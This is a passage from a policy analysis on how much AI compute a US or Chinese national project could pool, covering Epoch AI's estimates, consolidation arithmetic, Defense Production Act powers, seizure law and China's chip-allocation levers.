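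The factor for China is harder to estimate because nobody has published comparable figures for its developers. Dean puts the combined share of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 9% of the world's compute, an average of just over 2% each. A project with 8% would have about 3.6 times that average, equal to 19 months of growth at 2.25 times a year. The largest of the four companies presumably has more than the average, so 19 months may be too high. The AI Futures Project puts DeepSeek's share at barely 1%, which would raise the factor to 8 and the gain to 31 months, but DeepSeek is a poor baseline because other Chinese companies have more chips.

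These are months of compute growth, and progress in the models themselves may not keep up. Developers usually work up to a very large training run through a series of smaller ones, which test whether their methods still work at the next size. Berg and Ho call this a serial bottleneck because the steps have to happen one after another, however many chips are available. They suggest it may be part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and much more human effort to train than expected.

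Consolidation is also a one-time gain. A developer with a quarter of the national stock can grow faster than the stock by increasing its share, while a project that already has all of it can grow only as fast as the stock does. If the developer's compute grew at OpenAI's 2025 rate and the national stock grew at the world's 2025 rate, the developer would hold the whole stock in just under five years without a merger, and so would match the merged project.

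### Epoch's estimate for an American project

Berg and Ho's post, which Epoch AI published in July 2025, is the most detailed public estimate of how much compute an American national project could command. They neither recommend nor predict such a project. They assume that the US government starts it, private AI compute goes into it, and spending reaches the same share of the economy as the great projects of the past. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US output at its peak, or about $122 billion a year at today's scale. The Apollo programme brought NASA's budget to 0.8%, or about $244 billion, which is the figure Berg and Ho use.

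Their main result is that a training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training) by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times as large as the run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known at the time of the estimate, and roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

The post gives two other results for the same project, 1.2 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹, because Berg and Ho estimate the number of chips in two ways.

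The lower figure starts from a budget. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, and 80% of it goes on hardware. A dollar of hardware buys 22 billion 16-bit operations a second in the first year and 30% more in each year after that. The chips then work on one run for 100 days, at 40% of their rated speed, which is a normal figure for large training runs. They use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed:

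0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

Berg and Ho base the higher figure on the chip market. They add the Nvidia chips already in the United States, which they value at about $99 billion after depreciation, to the chips American buyers would purchase if Nvidia's sales followed their trend, an average of about $230 billion a year. They estimate that the total, 27 million H100e, could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

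| | Starting from a budget | Starting from the chip market |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed before the project | None | About $99 billion worth |
| Yearly cost | $244 billion, of which 80% is for hardware | About $230 billion on average |
| Size of the pool | About 17 million H100e (implied by the inputs) | 27 million H100e |
| Result of a 100-day run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The larger pool explains only part of the gap, since 27 million is 1.6 times 17 million but the higher result is 2.5 times the lower. The rest seems to come from assuming that the chips run closer to their rated speed. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, 27 million H100e would complete about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, they would have to run at about 65%, and Berg and Ho do not explain why they would. The headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, which corresponds to the pool of 27 million, is therefore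 the best supported of the three. Berg and Ho also estimated that such a pool would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, and concluded that chips would run short before power did.

The paper gives several reasons to doubt the estimate. A government seeking this many chips would push up their price, which the estimate leaves out. A national project might also begin during a war over Taiwan. If the war stopped chip production there, G in the share formula would stay close to 1. New chips would then add almost nothing to the project, and its size would depend on how many installed chips the government could take.

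### Pooling compared with extra spending

Berg and Ho estimate that the full project would gain about two years of progress, and that consolidation alone would gain about one. If compute grows fourfold each year, two years of growth is a factor of 16. Consolidation accounts for a factor of 4 to 5, which leaves a factor of 3 to 4 for the rest of the project.

Government money would account for little of this remainder. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware. The state would mostly be replacing private spending, and the country would end up with about the same number of chips.

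Much of the remainder probably comes from how the project uses its chips. The estimate has the entire pool working on one training run for 100 days, whereas real developers divide their compute among training, experiments and serving users. A private company could achieve this part of the gain without state control by putting all its chips on a single run for three months, if it were willing to cut off its customers and stop its other research.

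To separate extra spending from consolidation, compare the national stock with and without the extra money. If the money makes the stock s times as large as it would otherwise have been, then:

time gained = (ln(consolidation factor) + ln(s)) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

In the short run, the memory shortage keeps s close to 1, and more money would mainly buy chips that would have gone to other countries. Suppose the American stock, about 72% of the world's, was going to triple in a year, but Washington instead bought every AI chip the world produced that year. The American stock would grow 3.8-fold instead of threefold, so s would be 1.26. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is equivalent to two months of growth. Merging the chips already in the country would be equivalent to about a year of growth and, at least in principle, would require no additional chips.

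An Apollo-sized budget has also become smaller relative to what the world spends on AI. By 2026 spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times that budget. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If both companies kept growing at these rates for another year, they would together be spending about $310 billion a year. Most of that is rent, so it is not directly comparable with a budget for buying hardware. Still, to outspend the companies, the American government would now need a programme well beyond the scale of Apollo.

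### The consolidation factor with newer figures

Berg and Ho wrote before Epoch AI had published estimates of how much compute each developer uses. Those estimates make it possible to calculate the consolidation factor directly for the end of 2025. OpenAI was probably the largest developer, with 1.74 million H100e. The merged project's compute depends on which chips the government includes and how many of the chips sold by then were already running.

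| What the project pools | Compute (million H100e) | Consolidation factor | Time gained at growth of 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five leading developers' chips | 6.1 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All chips running in the United States, if installation takes two quarters | 8.6 | 5.0 | 14 months |
| All chips running in the United States, if it takes one quarter | 11.5 | 6.6 | 16 months |

The American totals are 72% of the world's operating stock of 12 or 16 million H100e. Berg and Ho's factor of 4 to 5 is more than a government would get by merging the five leading developers, and at or below what it would get by taking every AI chip in the country. Their answer of about a year holds up well, because taking everything, including chips that run advertising systems and serve ordinary cloud customers, would gain the government only about five months more than merging the leading developers.

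Errors in these inputs affect the time gained less than they affect the factor, because the time gained depends on the factor's logarithm. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. With the largest pool in the table, this gives a factor between 5.3 and 9.2, but a time gain of between 14 and 19 months. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total would be about 25% higher if it included the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them would lower the factor from 6.6 to 5.3.

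The choice of baseline matters more. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 and that Google DeepMind used less than half of them. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, it would have more than twice as much compute as OpenAI, without any government involvement. A project with every chip in the United States would have only 2.9 times as much compute as a DeepMind of that size, a gain worth nine months.

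The pool of chips has grown much faster than Berg and Ho expected. If chip sales kept up the 2.5-fold yearly growth reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and the United States kept its 72% share, the country would have 27 million H100e in operation around the end of 2026, a year earlier than they estimated. At the end of 2027 it would have about 77 million, enough for a 100-day run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% of rated speed. The estimates differ partly because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, and Google's have become a large part of the total. A memory shortage could still slow growth.

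The head start can shrink even as the national pool of compute grows, because the leading developers are growing too. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2026 while the American stock tripled, the compute advantage of a project with all the country's chips would fall from a factor of 6.6 to 5.0, and the time gained from 16 months to 14. Each further year on those trends would cut the time gained by another two and a half months.

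The two formulas can also be combined to test a milder policy, in which Washington takes no installed chips. Suppose that at the end of 2025 it had started a project around OpenAI and given it 80% of the chips added in the United States over the next year. If the American stock tripled, the project would have 20 million H100e at the end of that year, or 58% of the total. OpenAI on its own would have had about 7 million if its stock had quadrupled as before. The project would therefore have 2.9 times as much compute and be nine months ahead, not much less than the gain from merging the five leading developers. But OpenAI would have taken about 23% of the new chips anyway, so the gain comes only from the share above that. If the project got half of the new chips, it would be less than six months ahead.

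## What the US government can order chip makers and data centres to do

To give one project 80% of the country's new chips, Washington would need power over companies that have already promised those chips to other customers. Most of its existing power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA). Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in use: Title I (priorities and allocations), Title III (financial help for suppliers) and Title VII (definitions and smaller powers).

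All of these powers depend on the definition of "national defence". Neenan and Nicastro explain that Congress has gradually widened this definition, which now includes energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure as well as military production. A president could easily classify a frontier AI project as national defence.

### Priorities and allocations

Under section 101 of the Defense Production Act, the president can put contracts he considers necessary for national defence ahead of all others, and can require any company able to fill them to accept them. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent he thinks necessary. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could use it to get chips for a project but not to recruit researchers.

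The customer given priority can be a private company. In January 2001, the government used the Act to order gas companies to keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy.

The president must make two extra findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that meeting defence needs any other way would disrupt normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. An order for 50,000 chips would probably not need these findings, but a rule that sent most of a year's chips to one project probably would.

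A president could easily show scarcity while memory makers are sold out. The finding about hardship fits a single project less well, because Congress wrote it for controls that reduce a shortage's effect on civilians, and a project that took 80% of new chips would be the main cause of the shortage. But courts usually defer to presidents on national defence, so the poor fit might not stop a president.

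The Act also bars wage and price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution, so the government can move a project to the front of the queue for chips but cannot set a low price for them. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a chip company, so the government would have to rely mainly on the threat of prison and of a court injunction.

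The president can also restrict hoarding by designating a material as scarce. Nobody may then accumulate more of it than their business reasonably needs, or stockpile it to resell above the market price. If he designated AI chips, the government could act against companies that store chips they lack the electricity or space to run.

### One order for AI servers

The Commerce Department runs the priority system, which has two ratings. Suppliers must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before all others. Only the defence secretary or his deputy can approve a DX rating, and they reserve it for a few programmes. If many programmes had it, the rating would give them little advantage, as happened with the top wartime ratings.

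Suppose the Pentagon wants servers with the capacity of 100,000 H100e installed at a cloud company's data centre by June:

1. The Pentagon confirms that the purchase belongs to an approved defence programme. It then writes the rating, a programme code and the delivery date on the contract, with a signed statement that the order is rated.
2. The cloud company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must accept if it normally sells the service and can meet the date. If it cannot meet the date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more than it charges other customers.
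3. The cloud company puts the same rating on its order to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. The server maker does the same with its orders for chips, cables and cooling equipment.
4. Nvidia fills the rated order before its unrated ones.
5. Nvidia asks TSMC in Taiwan for wafers and packaging, and memory makers in South Korea for memory. US law gives these companies no duty to honour the rating.

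The order is still useful to the Pentagon, because Nvidia can fill it from chips that TSMC is already making for other customers. At Nvidia's rate of output in late 2025, 100,000 H100-equivalents is about three days' supply, and a million is about a month's supply. Customers without a priority rating would wait that much longer for their chips.

### Where US jurisdiction stops

The US government can use American law to change who receives the chips that arrive from Taiwan, but not to make Taiwan send more. In 2023, South Korea and the Pentagon signed a non-binding arrangement that lets each side ask the other's companies to prioritise its defence orders. Taiwan has no equivalent arrangement.

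The US government can place rated orders with any factory on American soil, whoever owns it. TSMC's plant in Arizona would have to accept them, although a chip made there may still need packaging or memory from Asia. The memory maker Micron would also have to accept rated orders in the United States, but its factories in Asia would be harder to direct because host governments might object.

The same problem applies to American cloud companies' data centres abroad. A US court could order Oracle's managers to obey, but the chips in Johor are also subject to Malaysian law.

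### Computing time as a service

To reach installed chips without seizing them, the government would have to use Title I on computing time.

The Act very probably covers rented computing time, although no court has ruled on this. Its priority power applies to "contracts or orders" without limiting them to goods, and its allocation power names services and facilities. Title VII defines services to include any effort needed for a national defence programme, and facilities to include services related to the use of a building. The Commerce Department's rules also apply to services.

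It is less clear whether the president would need the two findings on civilian markets, because that restriction mentions only a "material". Chips are clearly materials, but computing time may not be. If it isn't, the president could control most of the cloud market more easily than the chip market. A court might reject such an odd result, because the definition of materials also includes services ancillary to their use.

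A more practical obstacle is that Commerce's rules let a supplier refuse a rated order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their computing power, so rated orders could reach a lot of it. SpaceXAI exposed Colossus 1 to such orders when it rented the centre to Anthropic. Chips that only rank posts and advertisements on Meta's own sites are better protected. However, Commerce could rewrite this regulation or use the allocation power instead.

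Allocation orders can require a company to set capacity aside for rated orders, to take or stop a particular action, or to stay within a maximum quantity. Officials have rarely used them since the Cold War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used them in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country, but nobody has used them to free up capacity in a data centre.

### Who would pay

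A project with a top priority rating still has to pay for what it orders. If it received 80% of the chips added in the United States, it would have about 58% of those added worldwide. World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the project would cost more than $500 billion annually. Priority orders could produce a project of that size only if Congress paid for it or the favoured company could already afford most of it.

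Title III is far too small at present to cover the cost. It lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, promise to buy a product before it exists, and install equipment in private industrial plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal 2020, $10 billion of it for the pandemic. The world spends that total on AI chips and data centres in about five days. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, including money for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions.

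A different part of the Pentagon's request would buy more compute. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. If the Pentagon spent 80% of that on hardware, it could buy about 820,000 H100e at the first-year prices in Berg and Ho's estimate, or nearly 1.4 million at their third-year prices. The first figure is a little less than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The money was part of a $350 billion package that had no clear path through Congress in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January.

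### Agreements and information

Title VII gives companies a way to pool compute voluntarily. Rivals that divide customers or capacity among themselves normally risk an antitrust case, but the Act gives them a defence if they do so under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and the attorney general approves. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that President Trump invoked this provision in June 2026 so that munitions makers could discuss shared supply problems. The five leading AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to share data centres, but any of them could refuse to join, and the largest would have the least to gain.

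The government can also use Title VII to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used the DPA to make companies report very large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials who wanted to allocate compute would need a similar reporting requirement, because outside estimates of companies' compute are too imprecise, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta.

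### Powers to seize property

The DPA no longer lets the government requisition private compute, although Berg and Ho's estimate treats it as a way to do so. The requisition power in Title II lapsed in 1953, and according to a note in the Act's current text, Congress formally repealed it in 2009. Several other laws still allow seizures, but each has a narrow purpose.

| Law | What the government can take | When |
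|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | A plant whose operator refuses or fails to fill a priority order | Congress has authorised the goods solely for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme |
| Industrial mobilisation provision of the military code | A plant whose operator refuses an order for war materials | War has begun or is imminent |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Facilities for wire communication | The president proclaims a state or threat of war |
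| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Property of foreign persons or states involved in an attack on the United States | During armed hostilities or after an attack |

Section 18 is the most useful of these in peacetime. It could support the seizure of an American chip or server factory that refused a military order. It covers "articles or materials", so it is a poor basis for taking over a data centre, which sells a service. It also requires military use, so a project that also served civilian research or a private company's customers would not qualify. The Communications Act may cover the fibre-optic lines that data centres depend on, but it is a doubtful basis for taking the chips as well, because it was written in 1934 for telephone and telegraph networks.

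### The steel case and the cost of taking property

A president might try to seize data centres without a statute. President Truman tried this with steel mills in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court struck the order down by six votes to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to issue it. The Court noted that two statutes, Title II of the DPA and section 18 of the Selective Service Act, did allow the president to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them.

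Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. His view has since become the usual test. It would count against a president who seized data centres today, because Congress has repealed the general requisition power that presidents once had.

An allocation order is therefore the legally safer way for the government to gain use of installed chips, since the owner keeps title and section 101 expressly covers facilities. If one order sent all of a data centre's capacity to a single project for years, the owner could argue that it was in effect a requisition. That argument has some force, and the steel case is a reason for judges to take it seriously.

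The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. This is normally the market price, or the market rent if the taking is temporary. If the government took over Anthropic's computing capacity for a year at the rent Anthropic was paying in the third quarter of 2026, it would owe up to about $40 billion.

That money would go to the owners of the chips, and tenants would have a weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which it had only made impossible to fulfil, so it owed Omnia nothing. The DPA also protects suppliers from damages if they break a contract to obey an order. If the government ordered SpaceXAI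 to give Colossus 1 to another developer, Anthropic would lose the whole centre and might have no claim against the government or SpaceXAI.

### An Act on short extensions

The DPA was in force at the start of December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always passed it for limited periods, and recently these have been very short. The last long renewal ended on 30 September 2025, and the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense records that the Act lapsed that October and November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026, and the report's 2026 update adds that the annual defence law moved the date to 30 September.

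A stopgap spending law set the current expiry date by replacing 30 September with 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that in early December the White House was preparing for another stopgap, to last until 31 March, and that the annual defence bill was still unfinished. Either bill could extend the date again.

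Some powers would survive a lapse. The rules on voluntary agreements and the protection from damages are permanent. The Act also refers to a 1975 law that keeps in force the part of section 101 that lets the president direct materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies. During a lapse, Washington could therefore still give priority to turbines for a power station, but it could not place a new rated order for the chips the station would power.

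The effect of a lapse on existing contracts is less clear. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, concludes that during the 2025 lapse agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but could arguably keep placing orders under framework contracts that already had a rating. A short lapse might therefore have little effect on a project that had already signed such a contract for cloud capacity. After the Act lapsed in October 1990, Congress renewed it in August 1991 and backdated the renewal to cover the whole ten months.

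### What Washington has tried

The clearest official proposal for a single project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, and that the defence secretary give a DX rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Congress has not set up the programme, so the recommendation has not changed how chips are allocated.

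The proposed DX rating would also have been imprecise. If every AI company's orders had it, orders for AI chips would come before most other defence orders, but OpenAI's and Google's orders would still have equal priority. To favour one project, officials would have to give the rating to that project alone or allocate the chips themselves.

The Genesis Mission has gone further, but it mostly uses computers that the government already controls or can obtain by agreement. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research. Companies take part through partnerships, and the order does not compel private owners to give up capacity. Solstice, the largest machine planned for those laboratories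 at the time, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which is roughly 240,000 H100e, or 2% of the compute running in the United States at the end of 2025.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the AI developer Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and said he might either invoke the Act or label the company a supply-chain risk. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger to it.

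Anthropic did not give in. The president told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label instead of using the DPA. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California suspended the measures while the case continued. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model, so no compute changed hands. It also left the main legal question open. Under Title I, the government can make a company accept an order for what it normally sells, but it is doubtful that the government can demand a version of the product, or terms of use, that the company has never offered.

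The administration has used the DPA most actively for energy. In March 2026 an executive order gave the interior and energy secretaries their own DPA powers over energy, alongside the commerce secretary (Mondaq, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)*). In April the president declared natural gas pipelines, processing and storage essential to national defence, which allowed Title III funding for them. In October he added petroleum and waived some of the usual requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. More gas might eventually power more data centres, but these measures do not determine whose chips use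 the electricity.

Two steps in the autumn of 2026 dealt with AI directly. On 29 September the president and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. On 4 October the president chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Neither step gives the government new legal power over the companies' chips. Clayton's appointment could still make central control easier later, because one official would have regular contact with the companies the government would have to work through to allocate computing power.

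### Tighter orders, looser money

Congress is considering the DPA Modernization Act, which would change the Defense Production Act's powers to compel and to spend, and extend the law to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed extending the law to the same date without the other changes. Neither proposal had become law when Congress passed the September stopgap.

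The bill would let the president use Title I only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could narrow his discretion. The requirement would be a modest obstacle to an AI project, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. But he would have to do so publicly, which would make it harder to start a project quietly with a few rated orders.

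The same bill would make subsidies easier. At present, the government needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on purchases or subsidies for one industrial shortfall, unless the president waives the rule. The bill would drop that requirement and let the DPA Fund carry over up to $2 billion from one year to the next, instead of $750 million.

This would worry critics who think presidents already use the Act too freely. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising the industries they favour. The recent energy spending supports his argument. The latest recipient reported in Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) is a pipeline that will carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New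 York, a project only loosely connected to military production.

Supporters of an AI project can reply that advanced AI has a much better claim to be a defence need than a refinery does, and that chips really are scarce. That is a fair answer to the charge that "national defence" has lost its meaning. It is a weaker answer to the worry about favouritism, because an order giving one developer most of the country's new chips would be worth far more to that developer than any subsidy paid under the Act. The order would also cost the Treasury almost nothing if the developer paid for the chips.

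## How China directs chips and computing capacity

The Chinese government can influence who gets AI chips without the detailed statutory powers an American president needs. The state owns the main telecoms carriers and most of the banking system, and it approves large investments. Officials can also tell a company's managers what to buy, and often do so without publishing an order. Laws and plans document some of this control, but the only evidence for the rest is what unnamed sources have told journalists. The available evidence suggests that officials have so far worked mainly to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones and to decide where data centres go. Nobody has shown that they have gathered the country's chips for a single project.

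### Who controls what

The Communist Party's leaders set the aims, and ministries turn them into plans, budgets and instructions. The most important ministry for compute is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and supervises the body in charge of the national computing network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees chip makers and telecoms, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates internet companies. Provinces and cities supply land, electricity and often money.

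| Channel | Who operates it | What it does | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year and ministry plans | NDRC, industry ministry | Guides where data centres go and how large they are | Published plans |
| State investment funds | Finance ministry, state banks, local governments | Pays for chip factories and buys shares in AI companies | Public records for the main funds, press reports for many deals |
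| Instructions on foreign chips | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Tells companies whether they may buy Nvidia's chips | Press reports |
| Domestic-chip rule | Regulators | Keeps foreign chips out of new state-funded data centres | Press reports |
| Electricity discounts | Provinces | Lowers the running cost of domestic chips | Press reports |
| Customs checks | Customs service | Stops unwanted or smuggled chips at ports | Press reports |
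| Division of factory output | Officials not named in public | Puts Huawei first in the queue for scarce production | Press report |
| National computing network | National Data Administration, state carriers | Sends work to data centres with spare capacity | Published plans |
| Defence mobilisation | Legislature, cabinet and military commission | Compels production and requisitions property | Published law, with no known use on data centres |

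Most of these measures steer computing power rather than allocate it. Officials come close to allocating it only when they decide which companies may import chips or who gets a factory's output, and outsiders know least about those decisions.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026–2030 in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project, describes the plan's provisions on compute. Planners want computing clusters in designated national hubs and will "explore" building very large ones. They also want government bodies to buy and lease computing services, new data centres to be built where there is renewable electricity, and small firms to get cheaper compute.

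Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads these provisions as an efficiency drive. She reasons that officials can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but they can get more work out of the chips the country has. Local governments built data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or anyone would use them. State-owned companies and government agencies also like to keep their own machines. A state-backed think tank puts China's use of cloud services at about 28%, compared with 60% in the United States. This low cloud adoption helps explain why the chips are scattered over many small sites, though the figure doesn't measure how many of them are idle.

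Other parts of the plan suggest less central control. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes that the plan would give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach, partners and spending on state-funded projects. The industry ministry's more detailed plan of September 2026 also provides for many clusters, each with 10,000, 100,000 or more chips, according to *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* in the state newspaper Global Times. None of these provisions requires a private company to give up its chips.

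### The $295 billion data centre plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cited unnamed sources who said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on connected data centres. The figure is now much quoted for Chinese state spending. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. The discussions were at an early stage, and the ministries did not comment.

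Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, when they published guidelines on data infrastructure. The figure was then a projection of the total investment the guidelines would bring about. If both reports describe the same money, Bloomberg's added who would run the data centres, how the state would pay and how many of the chips would be Chinese. The only sources for the 80% requirement are still unnamed.

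Trivium China calls the state plan's roughly $60 billion a year "peanuts" because American hyperscalers were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026. The comparison is fair as a measure of ambition, but China's chip supply limits it more than money does. At the cost per unit of compute that Epoch AI estimates for two large Chinese sites described below, $59 billion would pay for data centres with about 750,000 to 860,000 H100e. Huawei's total output in 2026 is about 880,000 H100e, so the state plan could use nearly all of it before private companies bought anything.

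The state plan leaves out spending by private companies, which is also large. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecasts more investment than the state plan would make in a year. Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside the private data centres of Alibaba and Tencent. If the plan goes ahead, Beijing would own a large share of compute through its carriers, but it would still need some other power to direct the rest.

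The state also invests directly in companies, which gives officials a say in those companies but no claim on their competitors' chips. Its main chip fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, began a third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Earlier phases put money into SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the annual AI conference in Shanghai. They also report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, and that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can harm them there.

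### Which chips companies may buy

Chinese regulators have repeatedly discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that the United States allows them to import. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, Reuters reported that officials had approved a first batch of the more powerful H200 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg reported that none had shipped by June.

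In the reported approvals, the state chose the buyers. It can use import licences to allocate chips, since officials can let one developer buy a million and refuse everyone else. In this case, they reportedly divided the chips among the country's largest internet companies.

The rule is stricter for data centres with public money. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators had told new projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Reuters based the report on two sources, and no ministry has published the rule. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese chip, from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Moore Threads, passed a security review that could allow their wider use in sensitive sectors.

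Customs checks and electricity prices support the same policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that customs officers had tightened checks on chip shipments at major ports. A month later it reported that provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large sites that used domestic chips. Internet companies had complained that these chips used more power for the same work. The central government also wants data centres to get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. This target favours windy and sunny provinces but not any particular developer.

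By restricting imports of H200 chips, Beijing gave up compute now in return for a protected market in which Huawei and its competitors can grow. This is evidence against the idea that Beijing is already racing to concentrate compute, since a government in a hurry to build the largest possible AI project would probably have let in every H200 it could get. But a patient government that wanted a national project might also restrict imports, because Washington cannot cut off chips that China makes itself.

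### Who gets Huawei's chips

Of all new chips, Beijing could most easily direct those made in Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

The Chinese figure will be hard to sustain. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, which is better suited to processing a user's request than to generating the answer. Only about 240,000 have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. SMIC, which makes the processors, has little spare capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production process is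 running at over 93% of capacity. As of September 2026, only about 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre lines worked, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to CNAS figures that Heffernan cites.

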